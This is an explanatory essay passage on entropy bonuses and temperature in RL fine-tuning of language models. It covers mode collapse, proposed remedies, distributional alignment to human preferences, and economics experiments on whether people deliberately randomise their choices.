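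The test of the compromise used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF picked films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. The proportional policy won 60% of such comparisons, but gave every film at least 49% of its share of first choices. Proportional rules are also harder to manipulate. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite film gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and less than 0.1 under the compromise at α = 1.

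Xiao and colleagues answer the objection about better answers by limiting matching to prompts that depend on personal opinion and have no single correct answer. Someone who asks for the capital of France should not get a wrong answer in proportion to the number of people who believe it. Matching would be useful, in their example, to a restaurant chain that is deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90/10 or 20/80. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes α = 1 suitable for some prompts and a much lower value suitable for others. The chain could also ask the model for the percentages. *Sample What You Say*, a 2026 paper, connects stated percentages to sampled answers by aligning models to sample the distributions they state.

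Matching the raters' choices does not imply that anyone values variety. The raters compare single answers, so their choices don't show whether they would like a varied set. The entropy bonus only reproduces the disagreement in the data. If everyone preferred tea, the fitted reward gap would grow without limit, and a policy with α = 1 would output "tea" every time.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) obtains the target distribution directly, from data on human values that give the distribution of views for each question. It notes that few papers try to fit a model's outputs to such a distribution. It treats this as one form of pluralism, alongside models that present a range of reasonable views in one answer and models that users can steer towards a chosen viewpoint. When the distribution is known, a developer can train the model to reproduce it without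 converting choices into rewards, so no temperature is needed to convert rewards back into probabilities.

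## Is the spread that a temperature buys the same as variety?

An agent with a positive temperature α gives up reward to increase entropy, which measures only how unpredictable each individual choice is. Someone who asks for variety may want something else, such as results that differ from one another, a change from last time, or a group of agents that don't all do the same thing. These kinds of variety can be high when entropy is zero and low when it is at its maximum.

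### Four kinds of spread

Suppose a depot has 300 delivery robots, and each takes one of three equally good routes every morning. The table compares four ways of choosing the routes.

| How the robots choose | Entropy of each robot's choice | Different routes one robot takes in three days | Different routes the fleet takes in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot picks at random | 1.099 nats | 2.1 on average | 3 |
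| The depot picks one route at random for all of them | 1.099 nats | 2.1 on average | 1 |
| 100 robots keep to each route | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All the robots rotate through the routes together | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Entropy does not predict variety over time or variety across the fleet. Rotation involves no randomness, yet it gives each robot the most variety over time. When the depot makes one random choice for everyone, each robot's route is as unpredictable as it can be, but the whole fleet takes the same road.

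Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the results, so it doesn't measure how different they are from each other. If a language model has ten equally likely answers to a request for a dinner idea, its entropy is 2.303 nats whether the answers are ten different dishes or ten wordings of "make an omelette". Rewording often adds entropy with less loss of reward, since a reworded good answer is still good, while a different dish may be worse.

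A nat of entropy comes with more variety of meaning in some models than in others. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared three language models before and after fine-tuning, on four tasks, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to score variety of meaning from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token was associated with an increase in the log odds of this score of 0.69 in the original models and 2.01 in the fine-tuned ones. A score of 0.2 would rise to 0.33 in the original models and to 0.65 in the fine-tuned ones. These are associations from a regression, so they don't prove that raising α would have the same effect.

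Entropy per token and entropy per answer can also move in opposite directions. In story writing, fine-tuning cut Gemma-3-12B's effective number of choices per token from 8.7 to 2.2, but the entropy of a whole story rose from 692 to 892 nats because the stories got longer.

### Randomness without memory

A softmax policy gives the same probabilities whenever the situation is the same, whatever the agent did last time. If a diner picks at random from seven equally good dishes each night, her choice has the maximum entropy, 1.946 nats. She eats 4.6 different dishes in an average week, and her chance of eating all seven is 0.6%. If she works through the menu in order, she eats all seven every week, and her choices have no entropy.

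*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) studies this problem for an agent that has no reward and tries to visit all parts of its surroundings equally. In the paper's example, the agent starts between two rooms and has time for two visits. If it tosses a coin before each visit, half of its runs go to the same room twice. It visits both rooms equally over many runs, so the entropy of its visits across those runs is 0.693 nats, but the entropy within a single run averages only 0.347. An agent that remembers its first visit and then enters the other room gets 0.693 nats in every run.

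There is provably always a deterministic policy with memory that achieves the highest possible entropy within a run. A policy without memory falls short wherever it would have to randomise. However, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### How a low temperature leaves one answer

Even as a measure of spread in single choices, the temperature can buy very little. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers, a and b, under the best policy for a KL penalty:

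log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/α.

Suppose the reference policy π₀ makes two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. The better answer is then 2.7 times as likely at α = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it is about 10⁴³ times as likely, so an answer with reward 0.9 would in practice never appear alongside one with reward 1. The plain entropy bonus produces the same ratios.

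If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and α drops out. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy at α = 1 gives the two correct answers 52.6% and 3.5% of the time. At α = 0.1, it gives them 93.7% and 6.2% of the time. Lowering the temperature removes nearly all the wrong answers, but the ratio between the correct ones stays at 15 to 1. A plain entropy bonus would make them equally likely, so this imbalance comes from the reference policy.

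When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, α can determine which answer is more likely. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is 6.7 times as likely under the reference as an answer with a reward of 1. At α = 0.15, the lower-reward answer is still 1.26 times as likely as the other. The two are equally likely at α = 0.132, and at α = 0.10 the higher-reward answer is 1.82 times as likely.

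### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the best policy spreads evenly over all good answers. The designer sets a threshold for "good". Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm finds the one that is most likely under the reference, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + α log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

The added term cancels the reference probability. In the example with two correct answers, the rare one's reward rises by α log 15, or 0.27 points at α = 0.1, and each answer then appears almost half the time. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Above it, differences in reward no longer affect how likely an answer is, so if the threshold is 0.8, an answer with a reward of 0.81 becomes as likely as one with a reward of 1.

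In a simple test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. The table includes a version with the divergence taken the other way round, KL(π₀‖π).

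| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward from a separate judge | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| Adjusted reward, KL(π‖π₀) | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted reward, KL(π₀‖π) | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The adjustment increased variety of wording but not of meaning, which stayed below the untrained model's. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the last row offers much evidence of more kinds of answer. This fits the design of the method, which equalises individual texts regardless of how similar they are.

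The chemistry results follow the same pattern. Adding the adjustment to REINVENT, a method that trains a language model to design drug molecules, increased the number of unique high-reward molecules by 4% to 12% on two tasks. A measure of larger structural differences, which GX-Chen and colleagues did not try to optimise, did not clearly improve. At the lower reward threshold, it fell from 67 to 59 on one task and rose from 35 to 36 on the other.

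### Collapse during training

The ratio formula describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. When Qwen2.5-3B learned to output 1 or 2, the formula predicted that the original ratio between them would survive, yet most runs lost one number almost entirely. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace such losses to training on expected reward. For two outcomes with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages Aᵢ and Aⱼ, they show that the log odds change at the rate

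pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger push. Suppose they start at 30% and 20%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a single wrong answer has the other 50%. The odds grow to 4.8 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to 13 to 1 at 0.1%.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call the collapse inevitable regardless of the optimisation algorithm or any entropy bonus. The natural policy gradient multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so it would keep the odds at 1.5. An entropy bonus changes the objective so that the best policy makes equally rewarded answers equally likely. Their equation still explains how ordinary gradient training can lose variety that the objective does not penalise.

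Their remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by its current probability. Training can then settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The delivery robot from the earlier example, with routes worth 3, 2 and 0 points, would take them 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. This rule has no temperature, but it depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. Adding ten points to every route would change the split to 37%, 34% and 29%, whereas it would leave a softmax policy unchanged.

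The algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 correct answers give one solution and the other 4 give a second, the rewards for those solutions become 1.33 and 4. A floor on the estimated probability prevents extreme rewards. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that a trained model found.

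| Share of valid solutions found | GRPO | GRPO with inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, although the result for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and floor. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, so every combination beat plain GRPO.

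The drug-design results are harder to interpret because the baseline was unusually weak on one of the two tasks. On that task, REINVENT found only one molecule above the reward threshold in 5,000 evaluations, and the new method found 1,478. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments, on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT found its first 100 after about 1,400 evaluations. On the other task, the new method raised the number of molecules from 5,695 to 7,371.

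A grid experiment separates variety of results from variety of actions. Two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the first destination almost every time, a more lopsided split than the five-to-one ratio of paths. With inverse-probability scaling and the same bonus, the agent reached both about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

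### Right-or-wrong rewards

When every answer is either right or wrong, a policy that always gives the same right answer gets as much reward as one that uses every right answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a KL penalty breaks this tie. As α approaches zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed and the other probabilities rescaled, as in the zero-temperature limit for a single choice. But a real model may be unable to represent that policy, and when α is small, the reward for right answers outweighs the penalty for moving away from the original model.

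Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 are valid. The trained model generates each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the last. At α = 0.02, averaged over eight random starting models, 99.6% of its output was valid, but its entropy was 0.23 nats, equivalent to 1.3 equally likely sequences. In the main example, the ideal policy has about 2.0 nats, equivalent to 7.4.

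The model's limited memory cannot fully explain this collapse. Even without remembering the first symbol, the model can produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying the preceding symbol. A policy that splits its probability between these three in proportion to the original model is always valid, and it is closer to the original than a policy that uses only one of them, so it scores higher at every positive α. Yet in the main example, training at α = 0.1 put 97% of the probability on 000. The gradient method must have missed a better policy that the model could represent. Dymetman reports a similar collapse in a model that could represent the ideal policy, and attributes it to the optimisation path.

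Dymetman recommends objectives that reward covering all the valid answers. This limited model can spread its output over 000, 111 and 222 without losing validity, but it cannot cover all nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones. The policy that scored best on one such objective, KL(ideal‖π), was valid only 43% of the time.

### The case for entropy

Entropy takes little extra computation, because a language model already calculates a probability for every possible next token. The bonus therefore needs no second model and no judgement about meaning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) objects that token entropy measures local uncertainty, whereas diversity is a property of whole answers, whose entropy is intractable to compute. Exact calculation is intractable, but Cheng and colleagues show that the entropy of a whole answer equals the expected sum of the entropies at each step, including the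 choice of when to stop. It can therefore be estimated by averaging that sum over sampled answers.

An entropy bonus also keeps every option possible, which helps an agent that can learn about an action only by trying it. But a possible option can still be too unlikely to be tried. In the example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the worse answer has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³ at α = 0.001. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, the best policy gives every action a positive probability if the reference does. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but this is true only in the sense that no probability reaches zero.

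Another advantage is that the designer does not have to say how similar two options are. But the plain bonus still assumes that any two options on the list are completely different, and a designer who finds that unsuitable has to supply another assumption about similarity.

### What the substitutes require

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. It groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Ten wordings of "make an omelette" then have an entropy of zero, while ten different dishes still have 2.303 nats. The designer has to decide what counts as the same meaning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats two solutions to a mathematics problem as equivalent if they reach the same final answer. This suits the paper's purpose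 of ordering training problems from easy to hard. It would not suit a teacher who wants to see both an algebraic and a geometric solution, because the two would count as one.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and other diversity measures, most of them based on wording, varied across models and datasets. The paper presents this as evidence that semantic entropy captures something different, but the evidence is weak because noise in the measure could produce the same pattern.

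*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups solutions by how they respond to training rather than by what they mean. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to changes in the rest. The designer sets the threshold for how similar the responses must be. At 0.05, the groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model had identified, but a different threshold could merge or split the groups.

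Similarity-sensitive diversity measures how alike answers are instead of sorting them into "same" and "different". *SetPO* (2026) uses an embedding to give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, then calculates each answer's average similarity to a random draw from the model. The average of the negative logarithm of that number over the model's answers is a version of entropy that accounts for similarity. For ten equally likely answers with nothing in common, it equals the ordinary entropy, 2.303 nats. If one embedding gives every pair a similarity of 0.95, the result is 0.05 nats, and if another gives every pair 0.5, it is 0.60 nats. The choice of embedding can therefore change the measured variety more than tenfold for the same answers.

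To produce variety over time, the reward has to depend on what the agent did before. Suppose a diner gets 3 points from one dish and 2.5 from another, and loses 1 point whenever she repeats the previous night's dish. Alternating earns her an average of 2.75 points a night, compared with 2 for always ordering the better dish. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities earns her at most 2.28 on average, so randomness is a poor substitute for memory here. The designer must decide how large the penalty is and how far back it reaches. With a penalty that covers only the previous night, she alternates between two dishes, while one that covers a month could lead her to try everything on the menu.

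To assess variety across agents, the designer has to measure the results of a whole group together. Any of these measures can do that, but the designer has to say who belongs to the group. If thirty pupils ask the same model for an essay topic, their teacher cares whether the thirty topics differ. An essay competition with entries from a thousand schools needs variety across all of them, which it would not get if every class had the same thirty topics.

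## Do people have a stable preference that a temperature could describe?

When experimenters ask people the same question several times, many give different answers. One economic explanation is that people like to randomize between options, and in its best-known form, a temperature measures how strongly they like it. Experiments have found that some people do randomize on purpose, and that those who do so in one kind of choice tend to do so in others, but the temperature that fits their choices differs between tasks.

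### Entropy as something a person wants

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe a person who decides how often to take each option. She maximises

Σ [u(x) × p(x) − c(p(x))],

where u is utility, the economists' counterpart of reward, and p(x) is the probability of taking option x. The function c curves upwards, so she loses less by spreading probability over several options than by concentrating it on one. If c(p) = α × p log p, the objective is expected utility plus α × entropy, and she follows a softmax policy.

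The model restricts how choices can change from one menu to another. If a diner orders soup more often than salad from one menu, she must do so from every menu that has both. If adding fish to the menu makes her order soup less often, she must also order salad less often. A condition called acyclicity combines these requirements and excludes longer inconsistencies of the same kind. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when every option has some chance of being chosen, the model can describe a person's choices if and only if those choices satisfy acyclicity.

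Entropy requires more than acyclicity, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options must also be the same in every menu. Luce proposed this condition in 1959. If the diner orders soup twice as often as salad when those are the only dishes, she must still do so after the restaurant adds fish. With other functions c, the ratio can change from menu to menu, but the order of the two probabilities can't. Debreu objected to the logit model because Luce's condition is implausible when the new dish is nearly a copy of an old one.

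Even a person who meets Luce's condition reveals only utility divided by α, since a softmax depends only on that ratio. To estimate α, a researcher has to fix the unit of utility separately, for example by treating each dollar as one unit. The temperature is then in dollars per nat.

### The conflict with expected utility

Suppose two options are worth 1 each and α = 0.5. An even mixture is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 1.347, more than either option. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, values the mixture at 1, the average of its parts.

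The conflict comes from the theory's independence axiom. The axiom requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. If x and y are the two equal options, mixing each half and half with y gives an even chance of x or y in the first case and just y in the second. These must be equally good under the axiom, so the even mixture can't be worth more than 1.

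A person who values entropy may also be unwilling to accept the result of her own coin toss. Once the coin has landed, she has an option worth 1. If she applies the same preference, she would rather toss again than keep it.

Deliberate mixing does not by itself show a taste for entropy, because other preferences also favour mixing. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) credits Machina (1985) with observing that a person may want to vary her answers whenever her preferences are convex, meaning roughly that she likes a mixture of two equally good options at least as much as either one. Many models of choice under risk have this property.

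### Three explanations of the same probabilities

A person can follow a softmax policy without liking variety. In random-utility models, her tastes shift from moment to moment and she always takes what she likes best at the time. If the shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities are exactly a softmax. She may also have fixed tastes but make mistakes, because choosing carefully takes effort. Fudenberg and colleagues add that the same reward-and-entropy objective describes someone who is unsure of her own utility and hedges against the worst case, much like the robust agent discussed earlier.

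The explanations give the same probabilities but differ on what would make the person better off. With options worth 1 and 0 and α = 0.5, she takes the better one 88.1% of the time under every explanation. The table gives her average utility, including any value she places on entropy but excluding the effort of choosing.

| Why she varies her choices | She chooses | She always gets the option worth 1 | A machine draws for her with the same probabilities |
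|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to mix | 1.063 | 1 | 1.063 |
| Her tastes shift | 1.063 | 1 | 0.881 |
| She makes mistakes | 0.881 | 1 | 0.881 |

A person's choices may vary because she makes mistakes, likes to mix, or has shifting tastes. Always giving her the option she usually picks helps only if she makes mistakes. Letting a machine pick for her at random, at her usual frequencies, is as good as letting her choose if she likes to mix, but harmful if her tastes shift. Choice frequencies alone can't separate these explanations, so several researchers have offered people the option of letting a coin toss decide.

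### Repeating a question in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 people to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. In another, each question came up three times in a row, and participants were told in advance that it would. Only one randomly selected decision counted for payment.

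When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of people changed at least one answer, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Tastes are unlikely to shift within seconds, so Agranov and Ortoleva attribute most of this switching to deliberate mixing. In a questionnaire, 79% of those who had switched described it as deliberate, and many said they were hedging. Nearly all the switching happened when neither lottery was clearly better.

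On some questions, people could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. The coin gives the average of the two options minus the fee, so shifting tastes and ordinary mistakes don't easily explain this choice. Refusing the coin is weaker evidence against a taste for mixing, because someone who can randomize in her head has no reason to pay for the coin.

### A stable tendency to mix

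Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, tested whether the same people mix in different kinds of choice. They had 84 people make each choice twenty times on a single screen, and paid for one of the twenty at random. There were four domains:

- bets on winning $25 instead of $5, where one bet had a higher chance of winning than the other
- choices between a risky bet and a certain $15
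- a game against past players, with the distribution of their moves known
- games against other people in the room

A person counted as mixing on a question if she gave the same answer fewer than 18 times out of 20. In each domain, between 64% and 76% of people mixed on at least one question. Overall, 52% of people mixed in all four domains and 17% in none. If mixing in one domain were unrelated to mixing in another, those figures would have been about 25% and 1%.

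Two further tests rule out simple explanations for mixing. Mixing was just as common when a single draw settled all twenty bets, which gave people no reason to switch in the belief that a losing bet was "due" to win. In an online version, a sentence in bold red told people that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing the same bet every time, but this had no significant effect either.

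Mixing in the first domain is odd because one bet is plainly better, and people who mixed there had expected payments $1.21 lower than people who didn't. Agranov and colleagues therefore had 93 new people make the twenty choices one at a time, learning after each choice whether it was the one that counted. In this domain, 41% of them mixed, compared with 64% in the original experiment, and 45% mixed when they then made all twenty choices at once. Mixing between risky and safe options did not fall significantly.

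Some people mixed a better bet with a worse one by mistake, and a change of format corrected it. Someone who valued entropy for its own sake would have had the same reason to mix the bets in both formats. Confusion is a harder explanation to defend for the 41% who kept mixing, although many of them may still have been confused.

The results also narrow down what mixers could want. Suppose the better bet wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. By mixing them, a person can set her overall chance of winning $25 anywhere from 20% to 80%. If she cares only about that overall chance and settles on 60%, she should also settle on 60% when the bets win 75% and 25% of the time, because 60% is still available. People violated this rule in 82% of the comparisons where it could be checked.

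A softmax chooser would violate it too. If she takes the better bet two thirds of the time in the first question, which gives the 60%, she would take it 64% of the time in the second and have an overall chance of 57%. The violations are therefore evidence against preferences over final outcomes, but not against a taste for mixing. Agranov and colleagues find that a perturbed-utility model with such a taste fits the mixers reasonably well, but they call it unsatisfying, since it predicts that people mix because they like mixing.

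### The case that inconsistency is noise

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* They accept that some people randomise when an experimenter offers them the option. But they argue that ordinary inconsistency comes from noise in how the brain computes values, which causes more errors when two options are nearly equal.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyse the data of Agranov and Ortoleva, who had reported that differences in expected utility did little to explain who switched. The "hard" questions, where people switched, had gaps in expected value of $0 to $7.25, while the "easy" ones had gaps of $15 to $60. Since the ranges don't overlap, the label "hard" already captures most of how close the options were, and a separate measure of closeness can explain little more. This is a convincing objection to that part of the original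 analysis, but it doesn't explain why people still switch when they know that a question is a repeat. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that the brain may draw a fresh noisy estimate of value each time.

Their first experiment compared inconsistency with deliberate mixing in the same people. In the first part, 103 students chose between the lotteries in 37 pairs, seeing each pair four times but never twice in a row. In the second, they chose an urn with four balls for each pair, and the mix of balls set the probability of each lottery. If a student wanted a 75% chance of lottery A, she could choose A three times out of four in the first part and an urn with three A balls in the second.

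The students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, but their earlier choices matched its proportions in only 15.24% of them. Random draws at the chosen probabilities would have matched about 41% of the time, since four draws often miss the target proportions. The lower rate counts against the idea that the students were inconsistent because they were deliberately randomizing. For example, in 472 cases students chose an urn that gave a 75% share to the lottery with the higher expected value, but in 334 of those cases they had earlier taken that lottery all four times.

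Two online experiments tested the demand for coin tosses. In the first, with 225 people and a free coin, halving every payoff raised the share of coin tosses from 4.66% to 5.48%. Both a noise account and a fixed temperature would predict this small increase's direction, because halving the payoffs halves the gap between the options. The second experiment had 221 people and a coin that was sometimes free.

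| Price of the coin | Share of choices left to the coin |
|---|---|
| Free | 11.89% |
| £0.10 | 5.88% |
| £0.30 | 3.75% |
| £0.50 | 3.81% |

Three quarters of the people in this last experiment never paid for a coin. At temperature α, an even mixture of two equally good options is worth α × 0.693 more than either alone, so someone who values mixing at less than 10 pence has a temperature below about 14 pence per nat. This bound applies only if she needs the coin to mix. At the end, 90% of people said they had noticed the repeated questions, and 84% of those said they had tried to answer consistently.

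Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also have an explanation for the stable tendency to mix. Some people may have noisier brains than others, or may be closer to indifferent in every domain, and either group would look like habitual mixers. This fits the correlations between domains, but it fits less well with the twenty choices that people made side by side on one screen, where they only had to repeat the answer above to stay consistent.

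### Replies and new tests

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design with 109 students and new lotteries. When the repetitions were unannounced and far apart, students switched in 34.3% of cases for the easy pairs and 38.4% for the hard pairs. When the repetitions were announced and in a row, they switched in 20.4% of cases for the easy pairs and 27.1% for the hard pairs. This evidence suggests that over half of the switching remains when people know that the question is the same.

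Manghi and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain switching, but their lotteries are a weak test of the noise account. The two lotteries in one of the three easy pairs had equal expected values, so they were closer in value than those in any hard pair. The researchers also find that switching depends on the chances of winning nothing and of winning the top prize, and suggest that people's attention moves between these striking outcomes. If so, people who switch are not seeking entropy, because entropy depends only on how they divide their choices, not on the prizes.

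In one version of the experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026), people used a slider to divide weight between two lotteries, and the program mixed the two into a new lottery. Later they divided weight between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. Someone who built the mixture because she liked it best should then put all or nearly all of the weight on it.

Among people's mixed answers, 14.8% passed this test, slightly fewer than the 18.2% that random answers would produce. Noisy choice, in which a person tends to give more weight to whichever lottery she prefers, fitted 75.7%. Random answers would fit that pattern 60% to 69% of the time, so the support for noise is modest. The share who stuck with their mixture rose to 23.7% when the instructions mentioned that one of the lotteries would be a preferred lottery from the first part, apparently because some people had not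 recognised it.

Adeney concludes that mixing mostly reflects noise. The test is evidence against the explanation that people mix because they prefer the combined lottery as a prize. But it can't detect a taste for entropy, because a person with that taste would mix again in the second part. Suppose such a person, with α = 0.5, chooses between lotteries worth 1 and 0. She gives the first a weight of 0.881, so the combined lottery is worth 0.881 to her as a prize. If she then chooses between the combined lottery and the one worth 1, she gives the one worth 1 a weight of 0.56. Adeney's method would classify her as a noisy chooser, even though we assumed that she values entropy itself.

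### Is there a stable number?

Evidence that people have a stable tendency to mix does not show that they have a stable temperature. Agranov and colleagues classify people as mixers or non-mixers, and mixers can have a wide range of temperatures. Suppose one bet pays $25 with a 55% chance and $5 otherwise, and another pays the same amounts but with a 45% chance of $25. The first is worth $2 more on average. If utility is measured in dollars, someone who chooses the first bet 17 times out of 20 has a temperature of about $1.15 per nat, while someone who chooses it 11 times out of 20 has a temperature of about $10 per nat.

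Published averages give a rough idea of how much the fitted temperature varies. The first three rows of the table use the mixers in *Stable Randomization*. The last row uses *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), in which people could divide ten units of probability between a sure amount of money and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, people mixed whenever the sure amount was between about $5.30 and $11.90.

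| Choice | What people did | Implied α per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% chance of the larger prize | Took the better bet 11.6 times in 20 | $6.20 |
| 80% or 20% chance of the larger prize | Took the better bet 15.5 times in 20 | $9.70 |
| Risky bet or $15, as the bet's chance rises from 55% to 80% | Took the risky bet 6.1, then 9.8 times in 20 | $6.40 |
| Certain amount or an even chance of $20 | Mixed over a range of $6.60 | $1.10 |

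The first three figures are fairly close. At a temperature of $6.20, the mixers in the second row should have taken the better bet about 17.5 times on average. But that average excludes anyone who took it 18 times or more, and the exclusion alone would lower it to about 16. The third figure nearly equals the first even though it comes from a different domain, which is some evidence for a common scale within one experiment.

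The last figure is only about a sixth of the first. It is based on the assumption that people follow a softmax and round to the nearest tenth, so they mix whenever the softmax probability is between 5% and 95%. The figures are only approximate, because different people took part and a group average may not describe any individual. But the way people mixed also differed from a softmax. If we count only divisions that give each option at least 40%, a softmax at $1.10 would produce a range about 90 cents wide. Agranov and Ortoleva report that the ranges remain sizable under that definition.

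In quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of noisy play in games, each player chooses by a softmax over expected payoffs with precision 1/α. If precision were a fixed trait, people would mix between options equally in a game and in a bet with the same chances. Agranov and colleagues matched games to bets using players' reported beliefs about their opponents. The players took the better option 84% of the time in the bets and 70% in the games. If these were one person's choices, they would imply a temperature about twice as high in the games. Some of the difference may come from doubt about the opponent, but people still mixed more in the game than in the bet when they knew how past players had moved.

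Temperature also seems to depend on how often the experimenter asks. When people faced each choice only once, 91% took the bet with a 55% chance over the one with a 45% chance, and at least 94% took the better bet in the other pairs. Agranov and colleagues find these rates inconsistent with the mixing frequencies when each choice was repeated twenty times. A softmax applies to each choice separately, so the number of repetitions should make no difference.

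If the temperature is a fixed number of dollars, higher stakes should reduce mixing. Suppose someone takes the better of two lotteries 60% of the time. If she is asked three times, there is a 72% chance that she changes her answer. If all the prizes become ten times as large and her utility grows in proportion, she should take the better lottery 98% of the time and have a 5% chance of changing her answer. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the stakes of one question by ten, half of the people changed their answer, about the same share as at the original stakes. This suggests that α rises with the stakes, as it does under automatic tuning, but one question is not decisive because people who are exactly indifferent would mix at any stakes.

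Dominated options are a problem for both a fixed temperature and the simplest noise models. In the first experiment of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, one choice was between a certain 103 points and a certain 98. Only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent on this pair, while students were inconsistent about half the time on hard pairs with similar gaps in expected utility. A softmax depends only on the gap, so no single temperature fits both. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer models in which a person's attitude to risk fluctuates, because no attitude to risk makes 98 points better than 103.

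Early evidence also suggests that the preference reverses. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview, mentions an experiment in which people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change a softmax policy, so a positive temperature that fits a person's choices over gains would predict just as much mixing over losses.
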